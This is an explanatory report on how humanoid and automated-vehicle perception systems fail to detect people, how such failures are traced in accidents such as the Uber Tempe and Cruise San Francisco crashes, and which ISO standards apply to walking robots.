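# Perception failures in humanoid robots and how robot safety is assessed

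## How robots detect people and why detection fails in new surroundings

A humanoid robot has a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms and usually two legs, and is built to work in rooms, corridors and factories designed for people. It can injure those people by walking into them, striking them with an arm or falling on them, so its software has to detect them first. Humanoids typically detect people using cameras, depth sensors and a learned model, which is software that engineers fit to large sets of example images instead of writing its rules by hand. The model turns the sensor readings into a list of people and their locations, and an error in that list is called a perception failure.

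*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that key standards lag behind the technology. Research on humanoid safety is recent, so much of the evidence on how person detection fails comes from cars, drones and fixed cameras, and it applies only partly to humanoids.

### From camera image to stop command

A humanoid carrying a box down a warehouse aisle may fail to detect a worker who steps out from between two racks. Its camera turns light into a grid of pixels. Low sun can wash out part of the image, a dark aisle can leave the worker nearly the same shade as the rack, and the robot's own movement can blur the picture. A depth sensor adds distances, but it can fail too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that vehicle lidar, which times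 laser pulses, loses signal in fog and rain and on surfaces that absorb light, while radar works well in darkness but can produce ghost targets when its signal bounces off several surfaces.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes the usual design of the next stage, the person detector. A model scores many overlapping regions of the scene for the likelihood that each holds an object, and a clean-up step keeps only the highest-scoring region wherever several overlap. The output is a list of detections, each with a box, a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector can miss a worker if the model gives them too low a score, or if the clean-up step deletes one of two people who stand close together. Some detectors pick out candidate regions before deciding what each one contains. If no candidate region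 covers a worker, better labelling cannot recover them (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

The system then discards every entry whose confidence score is below a fixed threshold. Later software never receives these entries. If the threshold is 0.25, a worker whose entry scores 0.24 is missing from that software's input, just as if the camera had not captured them.

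The robot also needs the worker's position in metres, and a single camera does not measure depth. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran real pedestrian video through a complete chain of this kind, with simulated robots placed in the scene. Estimating distance from a person's apparent height gave typical errors of 1.72 m and 1.39 m in the two scenes. Mapping a point on the body to the known ground plane reduced these to 0.59 m and 0.51 m, but both errors still exceed the 0.5 m clearance used as the stopping limit in many of the tests.

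A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into one path per person and estimates each person's speed. Taiwo and Ekechi used a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next position and corrects the prediction with each new detection. Their filter kept tracking a person for at most two missed detections, or 0.8 seconds at their frame rate. With a short limit, the tracker loses people who pass behind a pillar, but with a long one, the robot keeps steering around people who have gone. Any tracker can also swap the identities of two people whose paths cross.

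The motion planner uses these tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a stop rule compares the distance to the nearest person with a limit. A poor rule adds errors even when perception is perfect. One rule in the same study measured only the sideways distance between robot and person and ignored depth. With hand-annotated positions, it never missed a danger, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were necessary. The stop command then has to reach the motors, and any delay between sensing and stopping means the robot acts on a position the worker has already left.

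Detection caused more of the missed dangers than any other stage of the full chain. The detector found 43% of the annotated pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. With the better distance estimate and a rule that applied a 0.5 m limit to the full ground distance, the system let the robot proceed in 56.7% and 77.5% of the dangerous cases, respectively. The cameras hung high above the street, so these rates do not predict how often a humanoid would fail. An assessor can still reuse Taiwo and Ekechi's method of tracing missed dangers to stages of the chain. A robot with the same pattern of errors needs a better detector before a better distance estimate.

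### The kinds of detection error

Assessors need separate names for these errors because they lead to different injuries and call for different tests.

| Error | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A person is present and the detector reports none | A shop robot reverses towards a customer crouching at a low shelf |
| False alarm | The detector reports a person where there is none | A hotel robot halts for a reflection in a glass door |
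| Position error | The detector finds the person but the software puts them in the wrong place | A kitchen robot swings its arm because the cook appears to be a metre further off |
| Lost track | The tracker drops a person who is still there | A hospital robot speeds up after a nurse passes behind a curtain |
| Misidentification: person as object | The detector finds something but gives it the wrong label | A cleaning robot treats a man asleep on a bench as luggage and works right up to him |
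| Misidentification: object as person | The detector labels a thing as a person | A warehouse robot waits for a coat on a stand to move |
| Misidentification: one person as another | The software attaches the wrong identity | A care-home robot hands a resident her neighbour's tablets |

If the software labels a person as luggage, the planner will probably still steer around them, but it will leave the same gap as it would for luggage. A function that must slow the robot near people will fail just as it would if the person had not been detected. The software may also label an object as a person, which is one cause of false alarms. False alarms waste time and make staff more likely to switch the function off.

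*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a trial of a park-cleaning robot whose vision system detected a standing child but failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. Detecting one standing child gives little information about whether the system would detect a child who is crouching or half hidden behind the grill.

### How the threshold trades misses against false alarms

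The invented scores below come from one imaginary scene with four people and four things that resemble people.

| In view | Score | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking towards the robot | 0.94 | found | found | found |
| Adult seated at a desk | 0.58 | found | found | missed |
| Adult crouching at a shelf | 0.41 | found | missed | missed |
| Child half behind a trolley | 0.22 | found | missed | missed |
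| Coat on a stand | 0.63 | false alarm | false alarm | ignored |
| Life-size poster | 0.55 | false alarm | false alarm | ignored |
| Reflection in a door | 0.48 | false alarm | ignored | ignored |
| Mop against a wall | 0.30 | false alarm | ignored | ignored |
| Total | | 0 missed, 4 false alarms | 2 missed, 2 false alarms | 3 missed, 0 false alarms |

The coat scores higher than three of the people, so no threshold can separate the people from the objects. Separating them requires a better detector or another sensor. An accuracy figure is of little use unless the manufacturer states the threshold used to measure it and confirms that the robot uses the same threshold in service.

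If dusk cuts every score to 60% of its value and the threshold stays at 0.50, the robot still detects the walking adult, who scores 0.56, but misses the seated adult, who scores 0.35. It now misses three people instead of two. Both false alarms also disappear, so the robot makes fewer unnecessary stops, and staff may think it is working better even though it has become more dangerous.

### What changes between training and use

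The dusk example is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shift in object detection, and three matter most for detecting people.

Glare, darkness, blur, fog or a different camera can change an image even when the people in it stay the same. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) darkened drone images by 4.5 photographic stops, which leaves about 4% of the light, and all three detectors they tested found nobody. On 300 real night images, 2 of the 759 people were found. Extra training on milder darkness recovered a little of the loss on the artificially darkened images, but the gain did not transfer to the real night images. This is a preprint by two high-school students. A person seen from a drone also covers few pixels, so a humanoid a few metres from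 a person would probably do better. The result still shows that detection does not always decline gradually as light fades.

The people in new surroundings, and their postures, can also differ from those in the training data. A detector trained mostly on pedestrians on pavements has had few examples of people kneeling, lying down or sitting behind a counter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how much more often pedestrian detectors miss people when an object hides part of the body. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher for hidden hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. The tests used street scenes, but a workbench, hospital bed or kitchen island also hides the lower body, and people at a workbench mostly stand still rather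 than stride.

Detectors can also fail on things that never appeared in their training data. A detector can only assign labels it has learned, so a worker in a full protective suit, a guest in a carnival costume or a man carrying a mattress on his head gets the nearest familiar label or none. Surroundings matter too, because detectors also learn from context. Deshmukh and colleagues note that changes in layout, scale and background affect both where a detector proposes objects and how it labels them.

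### Why a detector can be confident and wrong

A detector calculates its confidence score from patterns in the image. Training adjusts the calculation so that patterns found with people in the training images produce high scores. The same patterns also produce a high score when they appear on a poster of a person. Engineers call a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, so that about nine in ten detections scored at 0.9 are correct. They can check this on images like those used in training, but the scores may not be as accurate in new surroundings.

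How much calibration worsens depends on the detector's design. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detectors of the YOLO family, a fast and widely used type, kept fairly consistent calibration in bad weather, while detectors that work in two stages or use transformers, a newer type of neural network, showed larger gaps between confidence and correctness. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines two earlier studies and concludes that recalibration can correct the confidence scores in fog, but accuracy still falls. Both studies set their thresholds on familiar data, and neither guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions.

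Calibration also applies only to the detections a detector reports. As *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains, an object detector gives no probability that a region is empty. When it misses a person, it therefore produces no low score that could serve as a warning, and its output for a dark aisle with a worker in it can be identical to its output for an empty one.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, draw a lesson for humanoids from car crashes. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues interpret the core failure as the system continuing with high confidence after its cameras could no longer see clearly. The opening of an evaluation does not confirm that interpretation, but their remedy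 is sound either way: the robot should check the quality of its own images and stop early when they degrade.

### Why errors repeat from frame to frame

A camera delivers many images a second, and a person missed in one is sometimes detected in the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examined road users, such as cyclists, whom a detector found in a run of frames but lost for an instant. These gaps appeared in a few percent of about 8,000 frames, often when the best-fitting region switched to a neighbouring one. A tracker can bridge such gaps.

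Other misses last as long as their cause. If a detector fails on a crouching woman in a dark corner, the next frame shows the same woman in the same corner, and the same calculation gives nearly the same result. Motro and Ghosh show what happens when a tracker treats such misses as independent. In their example lidar loses a car for three steps, probably because the car is distant and black. The tracker starts with a probability of 0.999 that the car exists and assumes a 5% chance of missing it at each step. Three independent misses would have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, if the car were there, so the tracker's estimate that it exists falls to

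(0.000125 × 0.999) / (0.000125 × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11.

When Motro and Ghosh allow for a car that stays undetectable for a while, the model's estimate is 0.875, and the car was in fact present throughout. Because detection results in successive frames are dependent, a thousand frames of one person provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests, which matters when setting the required reliability.

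### Broken parts, software faults and performance insufficiencies

A robot may fail to stop for someone because of a hardware fault, such as a cracked lens, dead pixels, or a camera that vibration has knocked out of alignment. The cause may also be a software fault, such as a wrong timestamp that pairs a current image with an old depth reading. Or the detector may miss a crouching child even though every component works as designed. This is called a performance insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, such as low sun behind the child, is called a triggering condition.

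The car industry handles these problems under two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including broken parts and software faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 keeps the two apart because they need different measures, though keeping the two sets of documents consistent takes extra work. Replacing a lens or correcting a timestamp can fix a malfunction. Adding a second copy of the same camera and detector would not help the robot detect the crouching child, because both copies would miss her. Protecting her requires better training data, a different kind of sensor, or a limit on where and when the robot may work.

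Real failures can combine these causes. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. That camera might pass an inspection on a dry day.

### What is different about humanoids

A humanoid's cameras usually sit on a neck that turns and tilts, whereas a car's are fixed in place. Liu and colleagues recommend mounting them about 1.5 to 1.7 m above the floor and favouring a forward view, because computing power is limited. The robot may therefore have no current image of someone approaching from behind, and each head movement changes the angle from which the detector sees people. The angle alone can make a detector miss people. In a six-frame trial with a camera looking almost straight down, the detector that Taiwo and Ekechi used found 9% of the people. A humanoid looking down at a child beside its feet has a similar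 view.

The robot's own body and whatever it carries can also block its view. Liu and colleagues regard a blocked view as inevitable in close handling work. A large box held against the chest, for example, can hide anyone directly ahead. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) notes that a robot with a blocked view cannot reliably determine whether a person has entered the space its arms move through. The people most at risk are those who hand the robot things or work at the same table, because they are so close that there is little time to correct a mistake.

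Ordinary machine safety treats the unpowered state as the safe one, but a walking humanoid falls if it loses power, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also stresses that the robot has to keep balancing in order to stop. Even a false alarm can therefore carry some risk of injury if it halts the robot in mid-step.

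### Robots without a separate person detector

Some newer robots lack the separate person-detection software assumed so far. They instead use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", directly into robot movements. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, observe that this puts more of perception and control inside one model, so an operator may have little outward evidence that the robot has left the conditions it can handle.

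One study tested OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on simulated handling tasks. With clear images, the model completed 57 of 100 attempts. When a black rectangle covered part of each image and nothing else changed, it completed 17. A colour change of the same nominal strength caused no additional failures, so results for one kind of image change don't reliably predict results for another. All runs used the same random seed. They measured task success, so they don't show how such a model behaves when a person steps into its path.

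If a robot has a separate person detector, an assessor can place people in front of the robot, read the detector's list of bounding boxes and confidence scores, and count how many people it missed at the threshold the robot uses. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does not produce this list on its own. If the arm keeps moving towards someone's hand, a recording of the test does not show whether the model failed to detect the hand or detected it and moved the arm anyway. The assessor can measure only what the robot did, unless the manufacturer adds a person detector that works independently of the model and can stop the robot.

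## Telling perception failures from other causes in past accidents

A video of an accident shows that a robot hit someone, but not whether the software missed the person, detected them and moved anyway, or had no part in the movement because someone was steering the robot remotely. Press reports often assign a cause anyway, with phrases such as "mistook him for a box". An assessor who accepts these explanations will count the wrong accidents as perception failures and may then test for the wrong problem.

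### Questions to ask about any accident

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did software choose the movement, or did an operator or a fixed script? | A robot that follows a joystick or replays a programmed kick may not use person detection at all |
| What could the sensors register? | A simple light beam registers only that something blocks it, so it cannot confuse a man with a box |
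| What did the logs show at each moment? | The recorded labels, positions and predicted paths show whether perception was wrong, and when |
| Was there a safety function for this situation? | Without one, a correct detection may have had nothing to trigger |
| Was that function active? | Staff may have switched it off, or the person may have come in by a route it did not cover |
| Would correct perception have prevented or reduced the injury? | If the robot could not have stopped in time anyway, the cause may be its speed or its brakes |

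An accident can be attributed to a perception failure if software was choosing the robot's movement, the software's output about the person was wrong, and a correct output would have prevented the injury or made it less severe. If the evidence rules out any of these conditions, the accident is classified under another cause. If nobody has published the evidence, the accident stays unclassified, even if a video of it looks convincing. An accident can have several causes, so finding a perception failure does not rule out the operator's actions, the site layout or the company's decisions as contributing causes.

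### The death at a South Korean packing plant

In November 2023 an industrial robot in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check this one, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a Yonhap news agency report that the robot had "apparently failed to differentiate him" from the boxes. The headline of The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* stated the confusion as fact.

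The police disputed that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local station said the robot simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, and has no advanced AI. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said, "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box." He said that the robot's sensors identify boxes and that security footage showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably set it off.

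If the officer is right, the sensor correctly detected a real box, and the failure was that nothing kept the arm still while a man stood within its reach. The reports do not say whether the robot had a fence, an interlocked gate or a sensor to detect people, or whether the man had disabled any of them to do his work.

The cause is still unresolved. None of these reports names the type of sensor, and no official inquiry report appears to be public. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence led police to suspect human error more than the machine, though they were still looking for technical defects. The Independent also reported that sensor problems had delayed the test by two days, so a faulty sensor remains possible. The evidence does not support the claim that the robot "mistook" the worker for something else, so assessors should not count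 this death as a misidentification.

In an earlier accident in Australia, a palletising robot killed a worker without misidentifying him. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory who accidentally activated a light sensor, after which the arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the pickup station. He had entered the fenced area with the power still on, and a gap in the fence let people squeeze through without setting off any safety device. A better person detector would have helped only if someone had installed it and connected it to the arm. Closing the gap or isolating the power would have been simpler.

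### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The evidence is unusually complete because Uber gave the car's recordings to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

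| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
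| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her in time and the system tracked her until the crash, but it misidentified her, and a design choice made that error much worse. Whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. That left it with a single position, from which it could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

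When an object kept a label long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted its path from that history and a typical goal for the label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. The software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would move with the traffic, while she was walking across it. The software assigned no goal to an "unknown" object and treated it as an obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's path.

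The system gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, so a correct label in one frame would not have been enough either. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians while it measured their speed. An assessor who counts correct labels frame by frame could miss this weakness, because two detectors can have the same share of correct labels even though the one whose labels keep switching will lead to worse predictions in a system built like this.

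A rough calculation shows that a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the car room to stop, even with some delay in the brakes. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. From 44.8 mph (20 m/s), the car would have travelled about 26 m while the braking built up and another 16 m before it stopped, 42 m in all. At 3.9 seconds, it was 74 m from the point of impact. When the software first recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

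Emergency braking could still have helped, but Uber's software held it back for one second after recognising an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. When that second was over and full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the design called for only an alert and a gradual slowdown, so the software did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

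The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so the real result might have been worse.

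The operator in the driver's seat was the last protection, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

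The Tempe crash counts as a perception failure under the questions above, although a reader who saw only the probable cause would class it as driver distraction. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the wrong labels were a performance insufficiency rather than a breakdown. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after its label changes. This repair did not involve the sensors, and only the second-by-second record showed that it was needed.

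### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed the outside investigation with California's utilities commission as a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two documents into one.

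The taxi's perception worked for most of the approach. The taxi began tracking the woman 38.3 seconds before hitting her and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. Koopman criticises the taxi for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed its lane, because California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Speeding up was therefore a fault in behaviour that a better detector would not have prevented.

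The software then made a prediction error. It checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi lost track of her about a second later and then tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have avoided her. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

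Cruise employees and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi should have reacted earlier. The employees told Quinn Emanuel that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. Exponent's review of human reaction times partly supports them, since most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead. Koopman argues that the collision in the next lane was a warning, and that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw it.

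The software could command braking without recognising a person, because it had detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. This partly made up for the broken tracking but came too late to prevent the impact.

The clearest perception failures came after the impact. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported three from Exponent's analysis: errors about the woman's location, the part of the taxi that hit her, and the taxi's own location. Koopman's timeline shows how each error affected what the taxi did next.

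| What the software registered | What had happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An impact on the side of the car | The front bumper hit her and the left front wheel ran over her | The car began to pull over instead of staying where it was |
| A position outside the kerb lane | The car was already in the kerb lane | The car had somewhere to pull over to |
| No tracked person beside or under the car | Her feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera | Nothing blocked the movement |
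| Slipping wheels | Her body was resisting the wheel | The car slowed and stopped after about 6 m |

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the system briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but never classified or tracked them. The car's body hid much of her from the lidar just before impact, which contributed to the system's wrong conclusion about where the car had hit her. The taxi stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before setting off again. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. The wheel slip probably spared her worse injuries, because the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

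Exponent found no hardware or software fault, and Koopman takes this as evidence that companies must plan for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The San Francisco crash therefore counts as a perception failure from impact onwards. An assessor should still record the location error separately, since better detection of people would not have corrected it.

Both crashes involved cars on public roads, but a humanoid could fail in much the same way as the car in the second. After knocking someone over, it may also lose sight of them. If it then steps to recover its balance or clear the area, it could tread on the person. A test that ends at first contact would not reveal this.

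### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Three humanoid incidents spread widely as videos, and none comes with published logs.

During a public demonstration in Xinjiang, China, a Unitree G1, a small humanoid weighing about 32 kg, spun round while wearing a clown wig and kicked a watching child in the stomach. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the child was not seriously injured and that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The article also attributes the robot's apparent embarrassment afterwards to its human handlers, which implies remote control, but it cites no control record.

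If an operator triggered the kick or the robot was replaying a stored routine, this was not a perception failure, because person detection did not choose the movement. The questions are then why children stood within reach of the leg, and whether any function should have blocked a kick with a person that close. If the software chose when and in which direction to kick, a missed detection is possible. The public evidence suggests that an operator or a stored routine caused the kick, but does not prove it.

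The Macau incident is easier to classify. Arora (2026) describes a 70-year-old woman who stopped in the street one evening in March to look at her phone, then turned round and found a G1 behind her. The police said that the robot had not touched her and that a 50-year-old man was operating it remotely. She felt unwell, and a hospital examined and discharged her. The operator told the authorities that the robot had stopped because it could not get past. This was not a perception failure, because the woman was frightened by a robot that a person had decided to bring up behind her. The incident still matters when assessing robots for public places, because a robot can harm people without touching them.

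The third video comes from a shop in Russia. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, describes a customer pushing a standing humanoid. The robot staggered, paused, then moved towards him with its arms and legs swinging until staff and customers forced it to the floor. There were no reports of injury. The model, the operator and the manufacturer's explanation are unknown.

The site suggests that the robot may have been trying to regain its balance. Humanoids measure their own tilt and acceleration with inertial sensors, and a disturbed reading or a wrong calculation could send the recovery steps in the wrong direction. This would be an error in sensing the robot's own posture, and would not show whether it had detected the customer. The explanation is plausible, but remote control, a stored routine or a software fault would also fit the video, so the incident cannot be classified.

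None of the three incidents above is a confirmed failure to detect or identify a person. No published investigation appears to trace a humanoid injury to a perception failure, and no analysis of a later accident with another kind of robot appears to be as detailed as Exponent's. This short record is weak evidence of safety, because the three incidents would have been recorded the same way whether or not a detector had failed.

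### What accident records leave out

Official workplace records describe the injury but contain little information about the machine. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, lists accidents under the keyword "robot" with a date, industry codes, a mark for deaths and a one-line description, but it has no column for autonomy, sensors or software. The results include an employee who died of natural causes, so even counting robot deaths from this list requires reading each case.

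Individual entries can have just as little detail. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces a US record from 2019. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the arm struck them. Machines are often designed to treat a closed door as a sign that the enclosure is empty, so the interlock itself may have allowed the arm to move. The entry does not confirm this or record whether anything inside could detect a person.

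Japanese records have a similar gap. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026), a list of fatal workplace accidents, describes an agency worker on a welding line who, in June 2025, leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died the following January. The bureau coded the accident type as "caught in or between" and the cause as "industrial robot". Those codes don't show whether the robot had a sensor that should have stopped it.

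Workplace registers are also limited to workers, so they would leave out the child in Xinjiang, who was a spectator, and the woman in Macau, who was a passer-by. Humanoids in shops, hotels and homes will spend much of their time among people these registers do not cover.

Databases that collect press reports cover more accidents, but they repeat the errors in those reports. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599* ("Incident 599") relies on two reports for its account of the South Korean death. Its summary states that the robot reportedly could not tell the man from the boxes, but omits the police's denial. Anyone who uses the database to count misidentifications will include a case that the evidence does not support.

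Some places have stricter reporting rules for road vehicles, though the rules arrived late. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that, before the Tempe crash, the responsible Arizona bodies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies. Uber's own records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, the test car had struck an object or a parked car in two, and a pedestrian had vandalised the test car in two. None involved hitting a pedestrian, although the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The software could have switched labels on many pedestrians during those trips without this appearing in a list of collisions.

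A duty to report does not guarantee a full account either. Cruise filed 1-day, 10-day and 30-day reports with the national road-safety regulator, and the 30-day report mentioned the dragging (Smith, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about it by the morning after the crash, before Cruise first met with officials. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives planned to rely on a video and did not describe the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the company meant to mislead anyone. California's vehicle regulator nevertheless said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

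Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's published analysis to protect confidential business information. Koopman notes that the missing details include the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. An outside assessor cannot repeat the whole analysis without knowing that direction.

Assessors therefore have to ask manufacturers for evidence that public records rarely contain. For each incident and near miss, they need to know who or what was controlling the robot at every moment, what the sensors recorded, which labels, positions and paths the software produced, which safety functions were active, and what commands reached the motors. The manufacturer's logs should include detections below the confidence threshold, because a detector that scored a person just under the threshold may need a different repair from one that missed the person entirely. Without such logs, a manufacturer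 cannot rule out perception failure as a cause of its robots' past accidents.

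## Finding the standards and laws that apply

An assessor who asks a manufacturer for detection logs or test results needs to know which documents require the manufacturer to produce them. Standards are technical agreements that are voluntary unless a law or customer requires them, and most robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Laws bind manufacturers or employers, but usually set broad goals and leave the detail to standards. Each published standard covers only part of a walking robot's safety, and the ISO standard for robots that must balance is still a draft.

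### Start with the place of use

Which ISO robot standard applies depends first on where the robot is used, then on the type of robot. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the catalogue entry for the draft standard ISO 25785-1, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Robots in shops, hotels and homes generally count as service robots and come under ISO 13482.

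Some robots work on both sides of that line. A supermarket's stockroom may count as industrial while its shop floor does not, and a humanoid that restocks shelves works in both. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the revised ISO 13482, applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope. Under that wording, the service standard would cover the humanoid even if its stockroom work counted as industrial.

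The assessor then needs to know whether the robot stays upright without power, and who steers it. ISO 25785-1 does not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore exclude the remotely operated humanoid that frightened a woman in Macau, and would also exclude it because she met it in a public street.

| Robot and place | Where to start | What to watch for |
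|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot in a warehouse closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 (draft), with ISO 10218 for the arms | Rules on falling are unfinished |
| Robot with arms on a stable wheeled base in a factory | ISO 10218 for the arms, and ISO 3691-4 if the base is a driverless truck | Other wheeled bases need a separate standard, which ISO is drafting |
| Humanoid in a shop, hotel or home | ISO 13482 | The 2014 edition and its revision differ |
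| Humanoid sold as a medical device | Medical device rules | The ISO 13482 revision excludes it |
| Two-legged robot in a freezer store | ISO 25785-1 (draft) | The draft does not cover the hazards of extreme cold |

### What each standard covers and how finished it is

An ISO standard goes through several drafts, and a manufacturer may claim to follow any of them. A technical committee first studies a committee draft (ISO, 2026). The next version, the draft international standard, needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to a confirmation vote. Requirements in a committee draft can still change, so a manufacturer's claim to conform to one means little without the draft's date.

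In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3 and sits on the ISO committee. She expected publication around May 2028 and said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* gives 2026 or 2027, but Franklin's date is more credible because she is involved in the work and the draft must still go through two votes.

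| Document | Scope | Status | What it asks of perception | Gap for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published | Reliable safety functions, but no target rate for identifying people | Does not cover the hazards of moving about |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Detecting people in the truck's path and stopping | Excludes robots that balance actively |
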